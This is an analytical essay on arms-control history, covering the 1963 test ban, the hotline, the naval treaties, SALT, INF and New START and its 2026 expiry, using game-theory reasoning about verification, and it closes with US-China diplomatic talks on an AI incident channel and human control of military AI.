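American officials feared that the Soviet Union would keep testing in secret while the United States stopped. Senator Thomas Dodd warned that hidden tests could give the Soviets a neutron bomb or a warhead able to destroy incoming missiles. He could point to September 1961, when the Soviet Union ended the pause in testing with a large series of tests that it had clearly prepared during the talks. It broke no treaty, and President Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume testing at the end of 1959, but the Americans had seen how much a rival could gain by preparing while they waited.

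Khrushchev feared spies, and wrote in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was the kind of knowledge a rival could exploit. His suspicion had some basis. In 1959 Eisenhower had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Late in 1962 the Soviet security service caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the Americans and British.

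Kennedy tried to reduce the risk. He offered to accept any reasonable precautions on the inspectors' journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. He also suggested that the two sides could find a way to protect sensitive military sites. When Western negotiators repeated such offers in July 1963, Khrushchev compared them to a cat promising not to eat the bacon in the room.

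The Soviets proposed inspections that would reveal less, using sealed, unmanned seismic stations that the negotiators called black boxes, and offered to allow three. The Americans wanted at least seven and did not think the boxes could replace visits, because instruments alone could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy also complained that the three proposed sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so the boxes would do little to explain suspicious tremors in those areas.

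Many Americans had other reasons to oppose a full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was also concerned with relative gains, but he thought a full ban would probably favour the United States, because it already led in small, powerful warheads and the Soviet Union would struggle to catch up. Richards and Zavales think the Senate would probably have rejected a full ban even if Khrushchev had accepted an American figure for the number of inspections.

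### Where the ban stopped

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a pause in underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators finished the text by 25 July. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the speed to leaving underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections.

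The 1963 treaty has five short articles and no provision for verification. The signatories assumed that each could monitor the others with its own instruments. The treaty bans any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, where other states can collect it. The ban therefore covered roughly the tests that states could detect on their own, but there were exceptions. In 1960 the Americans had proposed banning underground tests above about 20 kilotons, which they thought they could monitor adequately, and the Soviet Union had accepted the threshold on certain conditions. The 1963 treaty allowed those large explosions. It also banned tests in space, although an American panel had concluded the year before that some of them would be difficult to detect.

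Permission to test underground helps explain why the parties could tolerate uncertainty about tests in space. A state that can legally test a warhead under its own desert gains little by secretly testing one in space, at great expense and at the risk of being caught. In the detection condition, T is only slightly above R, so even a low chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. McNamara had pointed out in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue its underground tests without worrying about Soviet cheating.

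Permission to test underground also won over the treaty's opponents. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty on four conditions, the first being an extensive programme of underground tests. Two explanations therefore fit the partial ban: the two sides could not check an underground ban, and powerful people in both countries wanted to go on testing.

Poor verification was a real obstacle to banning underground tests in 1963, but removing it was not enough to produce a ban. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales report, seismology had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. The superpowers still did not ban underground tests, and in the three decades after the early talks, they and four other countries carried out more than 1,500 of them, about one a week.

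The partial ban was still a capability limit, and it ended the superpowers' atmospheric testing, the main source of fallout. It was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because both governments could keep developing weapons through underground testing, which was more expensive. According to Shea's *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff*, a Cold War article that the CIA released in 1996, the Soviet Union was known to have conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, but it conducted a dozen or so each year afterwards.

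### Why the hotline was easy

The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, about five weeks before they finished the test ban. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, each had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. If the cable failed, they would use radio.

The two governments learned during the crisis how badly they needed a hotline. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and the Soviet government began broadcasting its messages on the radio to save time.

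Neither side can gain by cheating on a hotline agreement. Suppose a working link is worth 1 to each government, works only if both staff it, and costs each of them 0.1 to staff. If both staff it, each gets 0.9 (R). A government that leaves its end unstaffed gets 0 (T), because it has nobody to receive a message. The detection condition therefore holds even when the chance of detection is zero. A government needs to be only 10 percent sure that its rival will staff the link, compared with 50 percent in the original stag hunt, because it risks only the cost of its own operators.

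If one side stops answering the hotline, the other knows almost at once, without inspectors or satellites. The operators also sent regular test messages to find faults before anyone needed the line. Since both governments get the same protection from an accidental war, neither has much reason to worry about relative gains. Rivals can therefore keep such an agreement without any threat of punishment.

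A government planning an attack could still use the hotline to lie, so the link is most useful for statements that the other side can compare with what it sees. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to prevent the Soviet Union from misreading the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean, according to the Aerospace Corporation's edition of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). Soviet ships were there to watch the American fleet, so a false message would have been dangerous for the sender. The two governments used the link again in the 1973 war and modernised it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

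### What a crisis changes

As the missile crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that perhaps "as we step back from danger" they could make real progress on disarmament, and he named a test ban as a priority. Fear of war can make an arms race look much worse, which lowers P, the value of mutual building, in the detection condition. With T at 13, R at 3 and P at 1, the required chance of detection was 0.56 a year. If a crisis lowers P to −1, the required chance falls to 0.28, because a return to the arms race is a more frightening punishment for cheating.

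But the crisis did not improve the instruments for detecting underground tests. However much the two leaders wanted a treaty, there were still 75 unexplained tremors a year in 1963. The crisis may even have made Khrushchev less willing to admit inspectors, because his security service exposed Penkovsky as a Western spy at the same time.

The crisis changed the two sides' positions on inspections less than it first seems. Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections in December 1962 ended a year of refusals, but it only restored his 1960 offer. The Americans had come down from twenty to seven, but much of that reduction reflected new research showing that they had greatly overestimated how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. They had already told the Geneva conference in August 1962, before the crisis, that they would accept fewer than twelve.

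Worry about new nuclear powers also pushed both governments towards a partial ban. Kennedy wanted above all to slow China's bomb programme, and the Soviet Union worried about West Germany. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with the Chinese government, wanted to use the treaty to isolate it. A ban on atmospheric tests would leave newcomers with the more expensive underground method, so both superpowers stood to gain an advantage over outsiders. China and France refused to sign.

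The crisis mainly affected timing. Alarmed governments want agreements before the alarm fades, but ways to check compliance take years to develop, so governments are likely to settle first on measures that need no checking or that they can already check themselves. In 1963 these were a hotline and a ban on the nuclear tests that each side could detect on its own.

### Do small steps lead to limits?

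On the day of the hotline agreement, Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow. He and Macmillan had told Khrushchev that agreement on any one question would "inevitably help to create confidence" and so make agreement on others easier.

Smaller agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union came before or alongside larger ones, which suggests but does not prove that the smaller ones helped produce the larger. The hotline came before the test ban. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, a year before their first limits on long-range missiles, and in 1987 they set up nuclear risk reduction centres and signed the INF Treaty. But in each period both governments had decided that they wanted better relations, which could have led to both kinds of agreement. In 1963, Khrushchev's shift on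 underground tests followed the hotline, but also a conciliatory speech by Kennedy and a series of secret letters.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good test because it achieved its aims so well. The American and Soviet navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships as if to attack, and not to dazzle bridge crews with searchlights. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused because they wanted to keep watching Soviet ships up close.

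A captain could gain a little by breaking these rules, whereas a government would gain nothing by ignoring a hotline. But the other ship's crew would see the breach immediately and could photograph it, and their navy could break the rules in return the next day. Serious incidents became rarer even though the Soviet fleet was growing. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision.

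But the agreement never led to a limit on the size of either navy. The officers who met each year to review incidents trusted one another to follow the rules of seamanship, but they could infer little from this about what their governments would do with more ships. The agreement did not settle real disputes either. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

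The hotline did not slow the Soviet build-up. By the usual estimates, the Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 in 1986. The United States already had nearly 30,000 in 1963, so the Soviet leadership spent these years catching up. The hotline was meant to prevent accidental war, so the build-up does not mean that it failed. Two governments can talk reliably for more than twenty years while one of them greatly expands its arsenal.

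A channel may also fail when it is most needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The two countries' defence leaders resumed contact only after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. The simple hotline game leaves out the possibility that a government will refuse to answer. A government can use silence to show anger because the other side notices it at once. It may also think that a reliable line would make its rival more willing to take risks near its coast. The 2026 channel between the United States and China for AI incidents could meet the same difficulty.

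Marie-France Desjardins warned against overselling such measures in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996). A government can present a modest agreement as progress and then feel less pressure to seek a limit. The partial test ban illustrates this danger better than the hotline does. Public fear of fallout had done much to bring governments to the talks, and the treaty removed most of the fallout. Kennedy also had to support the Joint Chiefs' conditions to get the treaty through the Senate. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this support came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine. Governments did not sign a full ban until 1996, and the American Senate rejected it in 1999.

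The partial ban cannot have replaced a full one in July 1963, however, because Khrushchev had already withdrawn his offer of inspections. If it did any harm, it did so by weakening later efforts to reach a full ban. Actual limits can also provoke opposition instead of building momentum. Gallagher observes in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the missile agreements of the 1970s brought a backlash from Americans who said the Soviet Union was using arms control to lull the West.

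Some present-day analysts accept that limits may be out of reach for now. Lissner, in a discussion paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, still considers binding treaties the best form of arms control but advises the United States to pursue measures to reduce nuclear risks in the meantime. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) propose measures that could serve as stepping stones. One would let American and Russian inspectors visit a few storage sites to confirm that they held no nuclear warheads. Neither country would have to give up a weapon, the host could cover sensitive objects, and both would have to agree on each site.

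Unlike a hotline, such visits could help with a later limit, because they would teach the two sides how to inspect warhead stores without exposing too much. They would also show how much each side was willing to reveal. The weakness is that both must agree on each site, so a government could refuse to open the ones that mattered.

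## When have rivals limited their weapons all the same?

The great powers capped their battleships in 1922. In 1972, nine years after the partial test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to limit their nuclear missiles. The superpowers banned a class of missile in 1987 and cut their warheads in later treaties, the last of which expired on 5 February 2026. Four of these agreements show how rivals have shared out a limit and checked that it was kept.

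| Agreement | What it limited | Terms | How the rivals checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of large warships | 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | Spies and newspapers | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers on land | Satellites | Ran out in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it |
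| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero for both, after cuts of 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles | Inspectors, including a permanent post at one plant on each side | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads | 1,550 each | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in 2026 |

### Battleships but not bombers

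By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at a pace that strained their budgets. At a conference in Washington they agreed to scrap many ships and to start no new battleships for ten years. They also capped the total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each.

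Japan's admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. Even a government that cared as much about relative gains as Grieco expected could accept the 210,000-ton gap, because a race against a much richer country would probably have left Japan further behind. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight a naval war close to Japan. The bargaining was unusually easy for the Americans, because their codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60 percent.

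The treaty did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that the governments thought they did not need them. A French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a ship's keel without the world knowing, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship soon. Since a battleship took about three years to build, a rival would have time to respond. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses, like those on the American carriers and the *Atago*, because it was confident of noticing a large one.

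The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, and agreed on none. Civilians could become soldiers and airliners could become bombers, so counting a state's peacetime forces would reveal little about what it could field in a war. British officials complained that conscription gave France an endless supply of trained mechanics for its air force. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could clearly separate the military aircraft industry from the civilian one.

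Inspections could have worked. Allied inspectors had closely supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had succeeded. But Britain would not accept inspections at home. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried in 1933 about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain most wanted to hide its weakness from France, which it had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend against a German attack. French inspectors might have concluded that the promise was worthless. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn how weak its defenses in the Philippines were.

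Ships and armies differed in more than ease of verification. France feared a German invasion by land, and by the early 1930s Germany was demanding equal treatment. France would have hesitated to grant that even with perfect inspections.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. By then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Coe and Vaynman consider the naval treaties a modest success, because for over a decade the great powers spent less on large warships, although they went on arming in other ways. For example, they built cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, the Washington treaty's threshold for capital ships.

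### Counting silos from space

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze the number and characteristics of their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The Soviet Union refused. Eight years later it accepted the SALT freeze on missile launchers, along with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to 200 interceptors at two sites.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. By 1972 each side could photograph the other's missile silos and submarine yards well enough to count launchers without sending inspectors. To protect this method, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted more warheads to the launchers they were allowed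 to keep.

But the balance of forces also changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the United States had several times as many land-based long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have locked in its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken it. Parity cannot explain why the agreement limited launchers but not warheads, while better satellites can. Parity does better explain why Moscow would want a freeze at all, since even perfect satellites would not have made a permanent American lead attractive.

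Johnson had opened the way in 1967 with a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*. Johnson wrote that if he had to build missile defences, and more missiles to overcome Soviet defences, Moscow would feel forced to do the same. Both sides would then pay "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". Johnson was describing a prisoner's dilemma, and he thought both sides could see it.

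A balance across different kinds of weapons may be fair, but it is harder to defend at home than equal limits on each kind. The interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep 1,618 land-based launchers to America's 1,054, and up to 950 submarine launchers to America's 710. The United States accepted the smaller numbers because it had more bombers and more warheads, which the agreement didn't cover, so its negotiators could argue that the two sides were about equal overall. Many senators still disliked the gap in launchers. When Congress approved the agreement, it attached a resolution, proposed by Senator Henry Jackson, asking the president not to accept lower ceilings than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. Later treaties on long-range weapons set equal ceilings.

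### One factory gate on each side

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were smaller than those in silos and travelled on mobile launchers. They could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. When talks began in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with nearly free access to any site connected with missiles.

Soviet officials thought the Americans wanted to study the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons. Under the same rule, Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Even experts who usually supported arms control disliked the idea of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". American policymakers concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, and the CIA suggested having no inspections at all.

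From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower plan, in which each side would keep a permanent watch on only one plant. American inspectors lived outside a factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Americans therefore installed a sensor at the gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted one worked. Both governments understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they accepted the risk because a force large enough to matter would have been hard to conceal.

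The two sides argued over verification almost until the signing, after they had settled the limits. They handled relative gains by agreeing to the same limit, zero. To reach it, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but its sacrifice was smaller than that suggests. American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty could not reach the continental United States. Moscow also gained a good deal from the removal of 846 missiles that threatened its own cities.

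Earlier Soviet cheating did not prevent the INF Treaty. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and SALT II by developing the SS-25 and encrypting missile test data. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) note that Washington negotiated the INF Treaty while those disputes were still open, and that the two governments resolved them only in 1989. Egel and Vaynman conclude that a rival's past cheating need not rule out new limits.

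Cheating did help end the INF Treaty three decades later, when the United States withdrew after Russia deployed a missile that the treaty banned. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. If he is right, a limit that is fair at first may need adjusting as the parties' circumstances change.

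### New START

New START let each side deploy 1,550 long-range warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) notes that this left about 3,500 more warheads in reserve, so either side could have rearmed quickly. The two countries exchanged data twice a year and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide their design. Satellites had been unable to make that count in 1972.

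Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States judged in its compliance report for 2024 that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far beyond the limit. Much like the Admiralty in 1932, the United States could rule out a large violation without inspectors, but not a small one.

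Missile defence caused the most trouble over relative gains. If both sides had the same number of warheads, an effective defence on one side would make the other's worth less, so Russia wanted to limit American defences. The United States refused, as it has since leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, and agreed only to mention in the preamble that offensive and defensive weapons are connected.

### Do states sign limits to get ahead?

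*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue, each with its own theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and military lobbies want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means limiting those weapons and permitting defensive ones. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning limits that leave peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones. A state can pursue advantage by negotiating a lower ceiling for its rival, as the United States and Britain did with Japan, or by accepting an equal limit on a weapon that would benefit its rival more.

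The INF Treaty is the clearest example of an equal limit that favours one side. It banned missiles launched from the ground, of which the Soviet Union had far more, but not those on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong. Perkovich traces the American proposal for zero missiles to Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, who persuaded Reagan to make it in November 1981. According to Perkovich, Perle wanted to appear to pursue arms control so that Congress would pay for new missiles. Six years later, to general surprise, the Soviet government agreed.

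One side's pursuit of advantage explains a treaty's terms better than it explains why the other side signs. A rival would refuse a limit that simply favoured the other. Both may sign if each expects to gain at a different time. Maurer also thinks that successful treaties often appealed to several groups for different reasons. His main example is the ABM Treaty, which he argues its supporters used over its lifetime to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. The weaker side may also sign because it expects to do worse without a treaty, as Japan did in 1922.

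A commentator writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, also thinks that states seek advantage through arms control, but argues that the United States has usually lost out to its rivals over the past century. That view is hard to reconcile with the Washington ratio and the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty. The argument about cheating is stronger, since the German and Japanese governments secretly broke the naval limits between the wars.

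Domestic bargaining can also weaken an arms limit. Perkovich writes that American presidents usually have to win over the military with money for weapons that the treaty leaves out. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using the missile talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how American presidents get treaties through the Senate, finds that even under leaders with a reputation for favouring restraint, increases in other weapons partly offset the cuts. The limits written into a treaty can therefore exaggerate how much the two sides have limited themselves overall.

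### Parity and superiority

Many analysts think rivals will accept limits only when they are about equally strong. The SALT agreements and New START fit this view. Parity also removes most of the quarrel over relative gains, because identical ceilings preserve the existing balance. But Japan accepted limits in 1922 although it was not America's equal, and Egel and Vaynman think the United States should explore deals with unequal terms instead of requiring parity.

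The historian James Cameron argued in 2018 that leaders' beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to pursue arms control during the Cold War. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), argues that a state can benefit from competing in nuclear weapons even in peacetime, for example by keeping its alliances together. On this view, a state gains less from limiting its weapons than it seems to, because it gives up some of those benefits.

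Coe and Vaynman answer that a government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. In principle, it could negotiate a treaty that preserved its lead at a lower cost. The Washington ratio comes close to such a deal, but the failure of Johnson's proposed 1964 freeze shows how hard it is to get, because a rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept being behind. Beliefs about superiority therefore help explain that failure, and the change by 1972, better than they explain the INF Treaty, which eliminated missiles that the Reagan administration had just paid to deploy.

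### Does political upheaval help?

Satellites, parity and superiority change slowly, so none of them explains well why a treaty comes in one year and not another. Vaynman argues that the timing depends on domestic political volatility, meaning major changes in a country's politics that make its foreign policy harder to predict. A new leader or mass protests can make a rival doubt what it thought it knew about the country. Vaynman thinks this doubt can make agreement possible in two ways, though it usually looks like an obstacle.

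States that already trust each other to show restraint may not need a treaty. If one becomes less predictable, the other hedges by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that expect each other to cheat also have no treaty, because they see no point in signing one. If one becomes less predictable, the other may think restraint is now possible and risk a treaty, but only with intrusive inspections.

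In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 2 from mutual restraint compared with having no limits, and loses 4 if its rival cheats. Regular reports halve that loss, but the effort and exposed information lower the government's payoff by 0.15. Inspections reduce the loss to 0.5 but lower the payoff by 0.4.

| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Treaty with reports | Treaty with inspections | Best choice |
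|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Informal restraint |
| 85% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.23 | Treaty with reports |
| 45% | −1.30 | −0.35 | 0.23 | Treaty with inspections |
| 10% | −3.40 | −1.75 | −0.65 | No limits |

A government whose confidence that its rival will comply drops from 95 to 85 percent will want a lightly monitored treaty. When a government's confidence rises from 10 to 45 percent, inspections make a treaty worth the risk, even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

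To test the argument, Vaynman collected agreements between adversaries and recorded what information each required the parties to share. Her dissertation, which preceded the book, covers 1816 to 2007. She compared pairs of rivals that signed agreements with the many that did not, and measured volatility by changes of leader or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She used logit models, which estimate how a factor changes the odds of an outcome, to examine first whether a pair signed and then how much monitoring they chose. Leadership change and unrest both made an agreement more likely after she allowed for other causes, such as the balance of power. As she expected, their effect on monitoring depended on how the rivals had seen each other beforehand.

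Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached while each was uncertain about the other's politics. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and American officials disagreed about whether he was different from his predecessors. Late in 1986, Gorbachev's advisers noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman also examines the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, which followed food riots in Egypt and a change of government in Israel. She treats the Lahore Declaration of 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other of missile tests, as a hedge. The two countries were fighting in Kashmir within months, so a hedge may do little when a rival changes course.

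Her account fits the INF Treaty better than the others do, because the terms on offer in 1981 were much the same as those the two sides signed in 1987, but the Soviet leadership had changed. Her account does not conflict with the explanation she gives with Coe, since the new leaders in Moscow overruled their generals on inspections.

Vaynman's argument fits the SALT agreement less well. Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for nearly eight years by 1972, and the two rivals, who hardly trusted each other, chose to have no inspections. The proposed 1964 freeze is also an awkward case. Johnson proposed it two months after Kennedy's assassination, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him that October, but the two sides reached no agreement. Vaynman claims only that volatility raises the odds, so one failure does not refute it. But the United States changes presidents so regularly that almost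 any treaty, and most failures, will follow a recent change. The statistical comparison is therefore better evidence than a list of successes.

Vaynman's data cannot fully separate the effects of doubt from those of a real change of policy. She measures events that should make a state less predictable, but a new leader may simply want a treaty that the last one did not, as was the case with Gorbachev.

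### After 5 February 2026

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but by January, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026), he was saying "If it expires, it expires" and that he wanted other countries in a better deal. The treaty expired without an American reply to Putin, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Albertson's *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (2026) describes a confused last day. It began with a press report that the two governments had agreed to act in good faith for six months while they discussed changes, and ended with Trump refusing to extend the treaty and calling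 for a "new, improved, and modernized" one.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had already made the treaty unworkable by suspending it in 2023, and that China's build-up had made a treaty between two countries obsolete, RFE/RL reported. China's arsenal had grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and the United States projected that it would exceed 1,000 by 2030.

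The second reason is a problem of relative gains with a third rival. Perkovich writes that the United States feels it must be able to deter Russia and China at once, while each of them needs only to deter the United States. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, no ceilings could satisfy both unless China had none. Someone has to accept less than parity, which is easier if, as Johnson believed, extra warheads add little to security. The American government seems to have decided that extra warheads add more now than they did in 2010.

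Since February either side has been free to put more warheads on its existing missiles, which would be the quickest way to expand. Russia's total was already rising. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia has 1,796 deployed warheads, the most since 2017, after four years of increases, according to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24's *Россия развернула рекордное с 2017 года количество ядерных боеголовок* (2026). This figure does not prove a breach of New START, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

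The two governments have not begun negotiations on a replacement. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" because they would take a long time (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

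On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals. China has long refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Its position may be softening a little, since Xi's statement left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

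That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building them. He called such a cut "a hard thing for me to do". The United States has more than 5,000 warheads, so after the cut it would still have about five times as many as China.

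## Why have the United States and China agreed to AI talks but no AI limits?

The Shenzhen meeting that left nuclear arsenals alone also dealt with artificial intelligence, and was the fifth step Washington and Beijing had taken on AI in thirty months. Three of the five set up talks or a channel for messages, two were promises about how a state would use AI, and none limits what either country may build.

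### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where they discussed its risks and how to govern it, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of AI talks was due but never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025.

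During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted that the first meeting would settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

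That meeting took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it their first dialogue on AI under that arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on an emergency hotline for AI incidents. On 24 September a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

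Two days later the Chinese government did confirm it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the dialogue and the incident channel, which are nearly identical, except that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The White House also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it. CCTV News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about this, replied only that it respected the American wording.

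The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But as Berkowitz pointed out, they did not explain what kind of incident would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline between leaders can work without such rules because the leaders decide when to call. An incident channel needs such rules more because engineers at a private company may be the first to notice a problem.

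### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on American television the day after the summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He later described a narrower agreement that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the second.

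China's account contains neither promise. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Both versions present the remark about human control as Xi's own view, but list an action plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides.

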